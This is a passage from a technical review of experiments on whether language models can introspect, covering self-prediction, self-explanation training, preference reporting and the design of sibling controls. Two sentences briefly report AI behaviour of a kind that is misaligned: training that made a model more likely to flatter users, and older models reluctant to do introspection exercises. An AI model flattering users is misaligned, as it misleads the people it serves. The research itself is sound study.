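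The oracle's training questions were about things such as a text's sentiment or neighbouring words, so the correct answers depended on *t*. Since *w* was the same in every example, it could not help the oracle choose between answers, and mentioning it would usually have been a mistake. Training would then teach the oracle to ignore *w*, which the researchers later asked it to report. The parent's activations do not contain *w*, so the parent-trained oracle never learned to ignore it.

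## In text-only tests, does a model predict itself better than its close relatives do?

The main text-only comparison between models and their close relatives found no self-advantage. Song, Mahowald and Hu asked models questions about English sentences and compared each model's answers with the probabilities that it and other models gave to those sentences. A close relative can't benefit from shared internal coordinates in a text-only test, but it can still predict a model well because the two behave similarly. The researchers tried to separate the effect of similar behaviour from privileged access.

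### Measuring a preference twice

Song, Mahowald and Hu measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The *Direct* method asks the model nothing. It takes the log probability that the model assigns to each sentence and subtracts:

ΔDirect = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

One pair is "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is" in place of "are". If a model gave these log probabilities of −20 and −23, ΔDirect would be 3, and the model would be about 20 times as likely to write the first sentence as the second.

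In the *Meta* method, the researchers asked the model directly about the sentences. For example, they might show it both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and ask for the number of the better one. ΔMeta is the log probability of the reply that picks sentence 1 minus that of the reply that picks sentence 2. The researchers averaged it over both orders of presentation, because models may favour an option based on its position.

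If a model can access its own probabilities when it answers, its Meta scores should follow its Direct scores from pair to pair. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore correlated model A's Meta scores with model B's Direct scores for every A and B, including when A and B are the same model. This holds the explainer fixed and varies the target. Model A never has to predict anything about B, since the researchers only check which model's probabilities A's answers fit best.

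### Allowing for similarity

Since a model is always most similar to itself, Song, Mahowald and Hu looked at how the correlation changes with the similarity of A and B, and distinguished three possible patterns:

- *Uninformative Meta*: similarity makes no difference. This could happen if the models misunderstood the questions and answered at random.
- *Informative Meta*: more similar pairs have higher correlations, and a model paired with itself scores as high as its similarity predicts.
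- *Introspection*: more similar pairs have higher correlations, and a model paired with itself scores higher than its similarity predicts.

They measured similarity in two ways. The first used five categories, from closest to most distant: the model itself, a seed variant, the base or chat version of the same model, another model in the same family (often a different size), and any other model. The seed variants are almost certainly siblings. The second was the correlation between two models' Direct scores, which is always 1 when a model is compared with itself.

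An invented example shows how a self-advantage can disappear once similarity enters the calculation.

| Whose Direct scores | Similarity to A | Correlation with A's Meta scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| A's sibling | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| Larger model from A's family | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated model | 0.5 | 0.12 |

A scores 0.22 on itself and the other three models average 0.16, so A has a raw self-advantage of 0.06. But the other three models' scores fit the line correlation = 0.02 + 0.2 × similarity. At a similarity of 1, the line also gives 0.22, so similarity accounts for A's whole advantage and leaves none to attribute to introspection. If A had scored 0.30 on itself, the unexplained 0.08 would count as a same-model effect.

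### The experiments

Song, Mahowald and Hu tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. None had been specially trained to describe itself.

The first experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Of these, 670 came from BLiMP, a standard collection of grammatical contrasts, and 378 from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The researchers asked each model eight differently worded questions. Their main analysis covers only the 294 pairs on which at least 5 per cent of the models disagreed, because when every model judges a pair alike, the researchers cannot tell which model's probabilities an answer follows.

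The second experiment tested a simpler ability, choosing the next word. Each item was the beginning of a sentence with two possible continuations, such as "base" or "untrained" after a phrase about cosmetics that use olive oil as their something. There were four sets of 1,000 items:

- sentences from Wikipedia
- news published after most of the models' training data ended
- nonsense, made by replacing each word of the news sentences with another of the same part of speech
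- random sequences of words

The nonsense and random items have no correct answer, so two models cannot agree on them just by both being right.

### No same-model effect

The models performed above chance on grammar by both methods. Those with at least 70 billion parameters were more accurate when asked, and smaller ones were more accurate when judged by their probabilities. But the two methods often disagreed about the same pair, with agreement beyond chance of only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On the 294 contested pairs, the correlation between Meta and Direct scores never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. Correlations were higher on easier material, averaging 0.35 to 0.40 for the OLMo models on the full set of pairs, Wikipedia and news.

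In a first regression on the contested pairs, using only the five categories, unrelated models scored significantly lower than a model paired with itself, by 0.03. Seed variants, base and chat versions, and other models from the same family did not differ significantly from the model itself.

The researchers then added the similarity of the Direct scores to the regression. The last four columns of the table show how much higher each category scores than a model paired with itself, after allowing for similarity. If models introspect, these numbers should be negative.

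| Items | Effect of similarity | Seed variant | Base/chat | Same family | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested pairs | 0.103 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| All pairs | 0.200 | −0.017 | 0.026 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| Wikipedia | 0.396 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| News | 0.834 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Nonsense | 0.491 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.079 |
| Random words | 0.561 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.089 |

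Only one of the 24 numbers is negative, and it is not significant. The same-family and unrelated numbers are all significantly positive, so a model fits itself less well than similarity would predict. Song, Mahowald and Hu conclude that the answers contain information about language but show no sign of privileged access to the model's own probabilities.

A separate analysis of eight OLMo models, four at each of two sizes, avoids some of the problems of comparing very different models. Each model serves equally often as explainer and as target, so differences in how skilled the models are as explainers and how easy they are as targets cancel out. The effect of the explainer and target being the same model ranged from −0.011 to 0.008 across the six sets of items and was never significant. The analysis also included pairs of different sizes, which should have made a self-advantage easier to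 find.

### Could the regression have found introspection?

A model paired with itself always has a similarity of 1, so these pairs can't be used to estimate how the correlation changes with similarity. The regression estimates that slope from differences within the other categories and extends it to 1. The estimate of the same-model effect therefore depends partly on extrapolation, and it will be wrong if the slope is wrong.

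Model size may have distorted the slope. Larger models' answers generally fit probabilities better, and if larger models also resemble one another more, the effect of similarity will look too strong. When Song, Mahowald and Hu restricted the contested-pairs analysis to models of at least 70 billion parameters, the effect of similarity fell from 0.103 to 0.029. The same-family and unrelated figures became −0.021 and −0.015, the sign expected if models introspect, though neither was significant. The positive numbers in the table are therefore weak evidence that a model is worse at reporting on itself than its similarity predicts. This problem affects the seed variants much less, because their Direct scores are so close to the target's that the regression barely extrapolates.

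But using such close siblings makes a self-advantage very small. Suppose A's answers are a noisy report of its own probabilities, with a correlation of *r*, and its Direct scores have a correlation of *ρ* with its sibling's. If the noise has nothing to do with the sibling, A's answers will have a correlation of *rρ* with the sibling's probabilities, so

self-advantage = *r* − *rρ* = *r*(1 − *ρ*)

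With *r* = 0.2 and *ρ* = 0.95, this is 0.01. A model could be using its own probabilities, but so noisily that the OLMo analysis would probably not detect it.

The same formula shows a more basic flaw in the regression. Because *rρ* is proportional to similarity, a model that introspects in this way falls exactly on the line that similarity predicts. In the extreme case, where A's Meta scores are perfect copies of its Direct scores, the four correlations in the invented example would become 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Similarity accounts for all four, so the regression would find no same-model effect even though A reports its own probabilities perfectly.

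A better analysis would predict A's Meta score on each pair from both A's and the sibling's Direct scores, and test whether including A's own score improves the prediction. For the noisy model above, the correlation between A's Meta and Direct scores is about 0.06 after controlling for the sibling's Direct score. That would be borderline significant with 1,000 items and undetectable with 294.

The low correlations within each model are therefore better evidence than the regression. Even with a correlation of 0.25, a model's probabilities account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in its answers. If the models had reliable access to their probabilities and used it to answer, this figure should be much higher. This argument needs no comparison model, but it assumes that the questions call for such access.

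Only three of the eight questions about grammar and two of the six about the next word ask what the model itself would produce. The others ask which sentence is grammatical or which word fits better. A model can answer those from its knowledge of English, without reporting on itself. The main results average over all the questions.

### Would training make a difference?

Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly until they were fine-tuned to do it, so the null result may reflect a lack of training. Song, Mahowald and Hu chose models without this fine-tuning because they wanted to know whether introspection emerges on its own. They suggest that Binder and colleagues may have found a self-advantage because they fine-tuned their models and did not control for how similar the models were.

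Singh and colleagues also prefer to test models without such fine-tuning, because it may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. That is a good reason to keep the two questions separate, but a null result in untrained models is then weak evidence about what trained ones can do. Karvonen and colleagues found with real conversations that training does not guarantee a self-advantage either.

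Another possible objection is that the models did not understand the questions, but Song, Mahowald and Hu point to the models' high accuracy. They accept that larger, closed models might introspect in some other setting. Their abstract on the preprint's listing page states that language models "cannot introspect", but in the published paper they claim only to have found no evidence that models can, which is as much as the experiments support.

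### How later researchers read the result

Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, which he attributes to their privileged access to their own learned abstractions. He doesn't think this shows introspection, which for him requires some awareness of the model's own processing. But a sibling has learned nearly the same abstractions, so this kind of access would be privileged only compared with unrelated models.

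Mahowald has since described the result more narrowly, as a failure to introspect about language in "some (smaller) models" (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*). But size alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the two papers, because the earlier study included Llama 3.1 models of up to 405 billion parameters and the later one found signs of introspection in the 405B chat version.

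The tasks differ more than the models do. Lederman and Mahowald injected concepts into the models' activations, as Lindsey had done. At the best layer, Llama reported an injection in 31.7 per cent of its coherent responses but named the right concept in only 12.9 per cent. It reported none in 50 trials without an injection. The other model, a large version of Qwen, said "apple" about three-quarters of the time when it named a wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened without detecting what it is. That ability would be of little use to a model reporting which of two ordinary sentences it assigns a higher probability.

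Reviews from 2026 treat the evidence as mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* contrasts the grammar result with the self-advantage that Binder and colleagues found. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable.

In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) questions whether a model's probabilities are the right standard for judging its answers. He tested 17 models on 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasised. For example, if Mary gave one book to her teacher and one to her friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. The larger Gemma 4 models chose the right sentence much more often when asked than when their choice was inferred from their probabilities.

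Pasternak suggests that the probabilities of sentences with emphasised words are a poor guide to what models know, because models rarely emphasise words unprompted. In a second experiment he marked the emphasis with random symbols, which models would be even less likely to write. Accuracy fell proportionally more when it was measured from probabilities than from answers to the forced-choice questions.

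He argues that the two methods may test separate abilities of equal standing, loosely like producing and understanding speech. A model could then have good access to itself and still give answers about grammar that differ from its probabilities. This argument does not apply to the questions about which sentence the model would produce, because the model's own probabilities determine the correct answers to those questions.

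## Can a model's reports follow itself rather than its parent checkpoint?

After suitable training, a model's reports can fit its own current behaviour better than they fit the behaviour of the checkpoint it came from. Experimenters test this by scoring the same explainer's reports against the behaviour of both models, which keeps the explainer's ability and coordinates constant. The model and its parent share much of their behaviour, so a report that described only what they share would fit both about equally well.

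The comparison has no outside explainer in it, so it cannot show on its own that a model has access that others lack.

### Training a model on explanations of its parent

Guo and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B and gave it prompts that contained a removable cue. They used three tasks:

- multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as "Hint: A"
- judgments about whether a Reddit user had behaved badly, with a system prompt as the cue
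- requests that the model might refuse, with a system prompt about the user as the cue, for example that he or she teaches sex education

They recorded Qwen's answers with and without the cue and built the correct explanation from them. If Qwen answered A with the cue and B without it, the correct explanation was that removing the cue would change the answer to B. They then trained Qwen to give these explanations when it saw only the prompt with the cue.

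To limit how far this training changed the answers themselves, the researchers added a second term, called a regulariser, to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = −log *P*(correct explanation) + *λ* · KL(parent's answers ‖ current answers)

The first term is small when the model gives the explanation that is correct for the parent. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the parent's, and is zero when the two are identical. The weight *λ* on this divergence was 1 in the main experiments.

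The regulariser reduced the drift but did not eliminate it. Suppose the trained model now answers B with or without the hint. Its parent's explanation is still that the answer would change to B, but the correct explanation for the trained model is that the answer would stay B. Guo and colleagues scored the trained model's explanations against both.

On all three tasks, the explanations fitted the trained model's behaviour better than the parent's, although every training label described the parent. On prompts where the correct explanations for the two models differ, the trained model's explanation matched its own current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for the Reddit stories and 63 per cent for refusals.

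Across all the hint questions, the explanations were right about the trained model roughly 88 per cent of the time and about the parent 78.5 per cent. This gap implies that the correct explanations for the two models differed on 12 to 16 per cent of the questions, or about 200 of the 1,400 in the test set. The main result for hints therefore rests on fairly few cases, but Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two other sizes of Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

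Without the regulariser, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the parent better than the model that gave them. The model's behaviour had also drifted much further from the parent's. During training on hints, its two answers both matched the parent's in about 54 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for the regularised model. So a model can learn to describe its parent and keep giving that description after its own behaviour has changed.

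### Comparing the model with a sibling

Guo and colleagues checked whether the new behaviour was easier to explain by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the first trained model's explanations and behaviour. If the new behaviour were easier, this second model should have explained the first better than the first explained the original, but both scored 78.5 per cent.

This check is also a text-only comparison between siblings. The first model explained its own behaviour with about 88 per cent accuracy, roughly 9.5 points better than its sibling did, even though the sibling had trained on explanations of the first model's behaviour and the first model had trained only on explanations of the parent's. Song, Mahowald and Hu found no such advantage over siblings, but they tested models with no training in self-description, and the closest siblings in their tests behaved almost identically.

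The sibling's own behaviour had drifted too, and its explanations fitted that behaviour better than the behaviour of the model it was trained to explain. If each model works out its own answers and reports them, the sibling will be wrong about the first model wherever the two now behave differently, and the 9.5 points would measure how far they had diverged.

The training may also have put the sibling at a disadvantage. Guo and colleagues trained it with the regulariser, and their results show that regularised explainers tend to describe themselves instead of the intended target. An outsider trained without the regulariser might explain the first model better, since the unregularised explainer fitted its target better than it fitted itself. Until someone tests this, the sibling's 78.5 per cent is not a good estimate of the best an outsider could do. In the broader test by Karvonen and colleagues,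 which used natural prompts, an unrelated outsider with equal training data did as well as the model itself.

### Do answers and explanations share computation?

Guo and colleagues suspect that training teaches the model to reuse the computation that produces an answer when it explains that answer. They tested this on the hint task with activation patching. They paired questions that had the same hint but different correct explanations: removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question and not to the other. They then copied the activation at one layer and token position from one question into the other, and measured

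effect = (*ℓ*(patched) − *ℓ*(receiving)) / (*ℓ*(source) − *ℓ*(receiving))

where *ℓ* is the model's score for a particular output before it converts scores into probabilities. If the score is 2 for the receiving question and 6 for the source question, and patching raises it from 2 to 5, the effect is 0.75.

They measured this effect once while the model answered the question and once while it explained itself. The explanation prompt includes the original question, so the same positions exist in both. Across layers and positions, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the regularised model, 0.527 in the unregularised model and 0.20 in the parent.

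The parent's low figure is unsurprising, because even with worked examples in its prompt, it gave the correct explanation less than a fifth of the time. The unregularised model is a better comparison because it had learned to explain, though it explained its parent's behaviour better than its own. Its lower correlation supports the idea that explanations follow a model's current behaviour when they draw on the same activations as its answers.

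However, the 0.89 is for the answer the model gives with the hint. To explain itself correctly, the model also has to know what it would answer without the hint, and the evidence for that is weaker. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis for the answer without the hint, they found a positive correlation only when the answer would change for the question they patched from and stay the same for the question they patched into. They found no relationship in the opposite direction. This version of the test was noisier because the patched tokens differed between the two prompts, but they have no explanation for the asymmetry.

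### When explanations follow current behaviour

Guo and colleagues propose that explanations follow the current model if the training labels stay mostly correct for it as it changes. Varying *λ* supports this, because the effect appeared once *λ* reached about 0.005, the same point at which the model's behaviour began to stay much closer to its parent's.

They then separated closeness to the parent from closeness to the labels by generating new labels at every training step. A fixed share of these labels matched the model's behaviour at that moment, and the rest were random wrong answers. The model's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than the parent's when at least 70 per cent of the labels were correct, and fitted both poorly at 60 per cent or less. The model's behaviour matched the parent's only about half the time throughout, so it did not need to stay close to the parent for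 its explanations to fit its own behaviour. But most of the labels in the successful runs described the current model, so the fit is less surprising here.

In another experiment, the researchers gradually replaced Qwen's own labels with explanations that were correct for an unrelated model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while the regulariser kept Qwen's answers close to the original Qwen's. The two sets of explanations agreed on only 53 per cent of examples. Even when every label came from Llama, the trained Qwen's explanations fitted its own behaviour better than Llama's or the original Qwen's. They were right about the trained model 69 per cent of the time, down from 88 per cent with Qwen's own labels.

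This result complicates cross-training, because a model trained on facts about another model may partly learn to report facts about itself. Its errors about the other model would then look like a lack of access, even though it was describing itself. Guo and colleagues got this result using a regulariser that kept Qwen's behaviour stable, so the problem may be smaller in cross-training experiments without one.

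The Llama labels also fit poorly with a general threshold of 70 per cent, since they agreed with the original Qwen much less often than that. The threshold probably depends on the kind of error and on the learning rate. The experiment with random errors used five times the usual rate, because even many wrong labels did little damage at the usual one.

Changing the learning rate in the original setup produced evidence against the hypothesis. The gap between the model's score on itself and its score on the parent grew at higher rates and was absent at the lowest rate. The hypothesis predicted a weaker effect at higher rates, because they moved the model further from its parent and should have made the parent's labels less suitable. Guo and colleagues report the result as an open problem and suggest that large training steps may push the explanation to use the same circuits as the answer.

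The gap may be growing partly because, as the model moves further from its parent, the correct explanations differ on more questions, which gives the scores more room to separate. The share of those questions on which the model matches itself would better measure how strongly its explanations follow its behaviour. But the hypothesis cannot be fully defended this way, because the effect should have disappeared if the labels had become too inaccurate.

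The effect also depends on the form of fine-tuning. With LoRA, it was absent or slightly reversed at ranks up to 80, appeared at rank 96 and grew as the rank increased to 256. The low-rank models had drifted too, so a lack of drift does not explain why their explanations failed to follow the change. A researcher who used only low-rank LoRA could conclude that a model's reports do not follow its behaviour, when larger updates would have produced the opposite result.

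### Changing a model's behaviour on purpose

To change a model's behaviour directly, Binder and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned a GPT-4o that they had already trained to predict its own answers. The new training data consisted of 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, with no questions about what the model would do. They then took new prompts on which the model's behaviour had changed and scored its predictions against both its new and its old answers.

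| Model | Accuracy on new behaviour | Accuracy on old behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o, adjusted for predictability | 36.3% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4 | 33.6% | 12.2% |
| Llama 70B | 30.4% | 19.5% |

For the adjusted figures, the researchers resampled the test prompts so that always guessing the most common answer would work equally well for the old and new behaviour.

Llama's result differed from its average on one question, which asked whether its answer to a multiple-choice problem would be among certain options. Because this is a yes-or-no question, a prediction must match either the old behaviour or the new when the true answer has changed. In these cases, Llama's predictions matched the old behaviour 69.6 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o's matched the new behaviour 66.4 per cent of the time. The paper's chart for GPT-3.5 repeats the numbers from a different experiment,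 apparently by mistake, so it provides no usable evidence.

Binder and colleagues used only 1,000 examples because using more made the models lose their ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would help, but the team left these out to keep the experiment simple.

Guo and colleagues tested a more extreme change. While training Qwen to explain its answers to real questions with hints, they also trained it to answer nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". Although it received no explanations for the nonsense questions, it explained its behaviour on them with 90.5 per cent accuracy, and reached 79.8 per cent on nonsense questions it had never seen. A sibling with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions explained this model's behaviour only at chance level.

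That sibling had no way to know what the other model had learned, so its failure is weak evidence about exclusive access, but it does show that the explanations did not come from knowledge shared across the lineage. Guo and colleagues also mixed in more realistic material, including chat logs, web text and unusually warm replies that made the model more likely to flatter users. The models' explanations again fitted their changed behaviour better than the parent's.

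### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini can also report preferences they acquired through fine-tuning. They trained the models on 50 choices by each of 100 invented agents, who were choosing between things like refrigerators. Each agent had five randomly drawn weights between −100 and +100 and chose the option with the higher weighted total. An agent buying a flat, for example, might have a weight of +80 for ceiling height and −30 for floor area. The weights never appeared in the training data.

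The researchers then asked each model to make new choices, and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was using. The estimates had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the assigned weights. The researchers also asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute, using separate conversations so that it could not look back at its choices. The next table gives the correlation between these reports and the weights the fine-tuned models were using.

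| Source of the reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with no training on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained to report weights for other agents | 0.74 | 0.75 |

This comparison reverses that of Guo and colleagues by keeping the target fixed and using first the parent and then its descendant as the explainer. The parent fails because the weights are random and it has never seen the choices. The descendant's reports must depend on what it learned in fine-tuning rather than on common sense or anything else the two models share.

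But another model trained on the same 5,000 choices might report the weights just as well. Plunkett and colleagues could have tested this, because they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on identical examples. If GPT-4o-mini's reports fitted GPT-4o's weights about as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, the shared training data would be enough to explain GPT-4o's reports. Plunkett and colleagues did not report this comparison.

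Training on reports also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new agents, whose choices the models had to make up themselves, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. An outsider would have a better chance of guessing these preferences than random weights, because models probably share many assumptions about what people like in a flat or a breakfast cereal.

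### Stored descriptions and simulated answers

A model's reports can change along with its behaviour without depending on that behaviour. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training on choices may have given their models a separate disposition to state the right weights without introspecting. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this problem *causal bypassing*. In one of their examples, fine-tuning makes a model seek risks and also stores the fact "I am risk-seeking". If the model stopped seeking risks, it would still describe itself as risk-seeking.

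Stored descriptions could plausibly explain the preference experiment, since each agent needs only five numbers. They explain the results of Binder and colleagues less well. On unseen prompts, their changed GPT-4o predicted the first word of its new answers with 43.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 22.5 per cent for its old answers. A general fact about its new habits would help with some prompts, but the model would need a great many stored facts to predict the first word on each one. The unseen nonsense questions are hard to explain by stored facts for the same reason.

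In the main experiment by Guo and colleagues, the training labels described the parent even where the model had changed, so direct training on explanations would have made the reports less accurate about the new behaviour. The patching result adds some evidence that the reports depend on current activations. It does not entirely rule out a bypass, because a patched activation might affect the answer and the explanation along separate paths, which would also produce a high correlation.

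Self-simulation explains these results more easily. A model that works out what it would answer, then reports on that answer, will change its report whenever its answers change, so its reports depend on its current weights.

Simulation is not enough for self-monitoring, which Singh and colleagues say requires a second-order representation. They compare this to reflection in programming, where a program can get descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them. Guo and colleagues do not claim that their models have metacognitive awareness. To show that a model monitors itself, an experiment would need a case where simulation and monitoring lead to different reports, and in all these experiments they lead to the same one.

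## Which sibling controls are informative?

A sibling is an informative control if it resembles the target in everything except the property the experiment tests. Ready-made siblings rarely meet this standard, because developers fine-tune models to make them more useful, which changes their skills and prompt format along with their behaviour.

### What has to match, and what has to differ

A sibling control must at least share the target's lineage, and the label on a release is not always reliable evidence of that. The PolyPythia collection of small open models includes some that supposedly started from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that these models started from the same weights, and trained two new models that started from different ones. If someone had used the released models as unrelated controls and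 they had tied with the target, the tie would have looked like evidence that shared weights do not matter.

In an activation-reading test, the sibling's coordinates also have to be close to the target's. Experimenters can check this by comparing the two models' activations on the same text. If the coordinates aren't close, their unfamiliarity may explain a self-advantage, as with an unrelated model. In a text-only test, coordinates play no direct part, and the relevant measure is how often the two models give the same answer.

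A self-advantage can appear only if the sibling behaves differently from the target on the property in question. Suppose the two models agree on 980 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Only the other 20 can show whether an explainer is describing the target or the sibling. Random guesses would match the target on 15 or more of those 20 about 2 per cent of the time, so the explainer must match at least 15 for a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If the models never disagree, any description fits both equally well, and the comparison cannot test for privileged access.

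Siblings are harder to match on skill at explaining. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used concept injection and found that base models could not tell trials with an injected concept from ordinary ones. In one lineage, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Adding DPO to the preceding checkpoint with LoRA produced the same change. The earlier checkpoints are all siblings of the finished model, but they would score lower in a test like this because they cannot do the task.

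A sibling's willingness to answer also affects the comparison. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspection exercises, and that variants trained to avoid refusals did better. A simple check is to have the target and the sibling both explain a third model, such as their parent. If the sibling does worse there too, a lack of skill explains at least part of its deficit in explaining the target.

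Both explainers also need the same training data and the same prompt format. Fine-tuned behaviour can depend heavily on the prompt. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model in a way that gave it a preference for wolves. At one setting, the model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with an empty system prompt. The experiment did not involve self-explanation, but a model that has learned to explain itself in one format could easily do worse in another. If a base model answers in plain text while the target answers in its usual chat format, the base model may do worse for this reason alone.

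### Five possible controls

The usual candidate controls meet these conditions to different degrees. A control rules out a rival explanation if that explanation could not account for a self-advantage over the control.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | Coordinates; anything the model already knew before fine-tuning | The parent may lack the skill or the chat format |
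| Instruction-tuned version | Coordinates, if they remain close | Its skill and format differ from the target's |
| Second fine-tune with another trait | Coordinates, skill, format and the general effects of fine-tuning | The two traits may overlap |
| Branch with different data order | Coordinates and most similarity of behaviour | Almost no difference is left to detect |
| Independent seed, same data | Shared data and training recipe | Its coordinates are unfamiliar |

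The parent is the natural choice for showing that a report depends on something the model learned in fine-tuning, but a poor choice for showing that the model has better access to itself than other models do, because the parent never learned what the report is about and may also be worse at answering questions.

When the sibling is an instruction-tuned version of the target, whether the target shows a self-advantage can depend on the scoring method. Li and colleagues compared the two as explainers on held-out directions from Llama-3.1-8B. The Instruct version scored 2.4 points below the target on how well its descriptions predicted the target's responses. But when a language model judged how closely each description matched the published one, the two scored about the same (77.1 for the Instruct version and 76.2 for the target). In Gemma, the instruction-tuned sibling scored higher than the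 target.

A second model fine-tuned to have a different trait avoids most of these problems. Researchers can train it from the same checkpoint, with the same amount of data and the same settings, so it differs from the target mainly in the trait. Two branches that differ only in data order are too similar for a direct test, but they make a good placebo. Neither has a trait that the other lacks, so the gap between their scores shows how much variation to expect from training noise.

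If a model trained from an independent seed predicts the target as well as a sibling does in a text-only test, the sibling's success probably came from shared data rather than shared weights. In an activation-reading test, the independent-seed model has the same disadvantage as any unrelated model unless researchers first fit a map between its activation coordinates and the target's.

### Giving siblings random traits

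The strongest design extends the second fine-tune to several siblings. It works as follows:

1. Make *k* copies of one checkpoint that already has the skill of explaining.
2. Draw lots to decide which copy gets which hidden trait, then fine-tune each copy on its trait by the same method.
3. Have every copy explain every copy, including itself, with the same evidence about each target.
4. Put the scores in a grid, with explainers as rows and targets as columns. The diagonal holds each model's score on itself.
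5. Compare the diagonal's total with the totals from every other way of pairing explainers with targets.

The evidence in step 3 might be 50 of the target's answers or its activations on neutral text. Without this evidence, the other siblings could only guess the target's randomly chosen trait, and the target would outperform them just because it had learned that trait.

The scores below are invented.

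| Explainer | Target A | Target B | Target C | Target D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| B | 54 | 60 | 43 | 56 |
| C | 48 | 47 | 49 | 50 |
| D | 57 | 55 | 46 | 65 |

The diagonal totals 62 + 60 + 49 + 65 = 236. Four explainers and four targets can be paired one-to-one in 4! = 24 ways. The second-highest total is 222, from the pairing in which B and D explain each other. Only 1 of the 24 pairings reaches 236, so the *p*-value is 1/24, or about 0.042.

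This calculation needs no assumption about which models are skilled or which traits are easy. Every pairing uses each explainer once and each target once, so under the additive breakdown used earlier, all 24 totals contain the same skill and ease terms and differ only in their match terms. Explainer C shows why this is useful. It describes D slightly better than it describes itself, but this is not good evidence against a self-advantage, because D is an easy target that every sibling describes well, and C is still the best explainer of C. Averaged over the grid, the self-advantage is 59.0 − 50.2 = 8.8 points.

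Random assignment justifies the *p*-value. If a copy's scores as an explainer would have been the same whichever trait it received, each of the *k*! pairings was equally likely to end up on the diagonal, and the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/*k*!.

| Siblings | Possible pairings | Smallest *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.0014 |

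A *p*-value below 0.05 therefore requires at least four siblings, and one below 0.01 requires at least five. Adding test questions makes each score more precise but does not lower these limits, because they depend on the number of models. Ten siblings give about 3.6 million pairings, so researchers would normally check a random sample. Tang and colleagues used 20,000 random permutations in each of their tests, which addressed a different question, so the smallest possible *p*-value was 0.00005.

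Siblings should have traits that are as different as possible. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how much training a student on data from a teacher with one trait, such as a love of emerald green, also raised the student's probability of expressing other traits. Similar traits rose together, especially early in training. If two siblings were trained to love similar colours, each would describe the other fairly well, and any advantage in describing itself would be harder to see.

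A remaining weakness is that explainer A differs from the other siblings both in being the target and in having the target's trait. A model that shares the trait could recognise it more easily in the evidence, or describe the target correctly by reporting its own behaviour. Training each trait into two siblings ("twins"), with the data in a different order, would separate these explanations. For each trait, one compares the total of the twins' scores on themselves with the total of their scores on each other. If only the trait matters, either total is equally likely to be larger. With five traits and ten siblings, the self-scores would be higher in all five comparisons by chance with a probability of 1/2⁵, or about 0.031. However, twins behave very much alike, so a real self-advantage over a twin would be small.

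### Published studies that come close

The hidden-word experiment by Bersia and Gaintseva is close to the right design, with five traits and a matching oracle for each. However, each oracle was a separate fine-tune of the parent model, so one model is explaining another even when the oracle matches the trait.

Their diagonal was also lower than the rest of the grid, apparently because each oracle had learned to ignore its own word. This is a good reason to teach the explaining skill before adding the traits, as in step 1. But Binder and colleagues found that too much further training made their models lose the ability to predict themselves, so experimenters would have to keep the trait training short and check afterwards that the models still have the skill.

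Plunkett and colleagues used randomly drawn traits (preference weights) but taught the same ones to both of their models. Guo and colleagues' test with nonsense questions had only one pair of siblings, and one sibling had no evidence about what the other had learned. Li and colleagues' feature experiment had several explainers but only one target.

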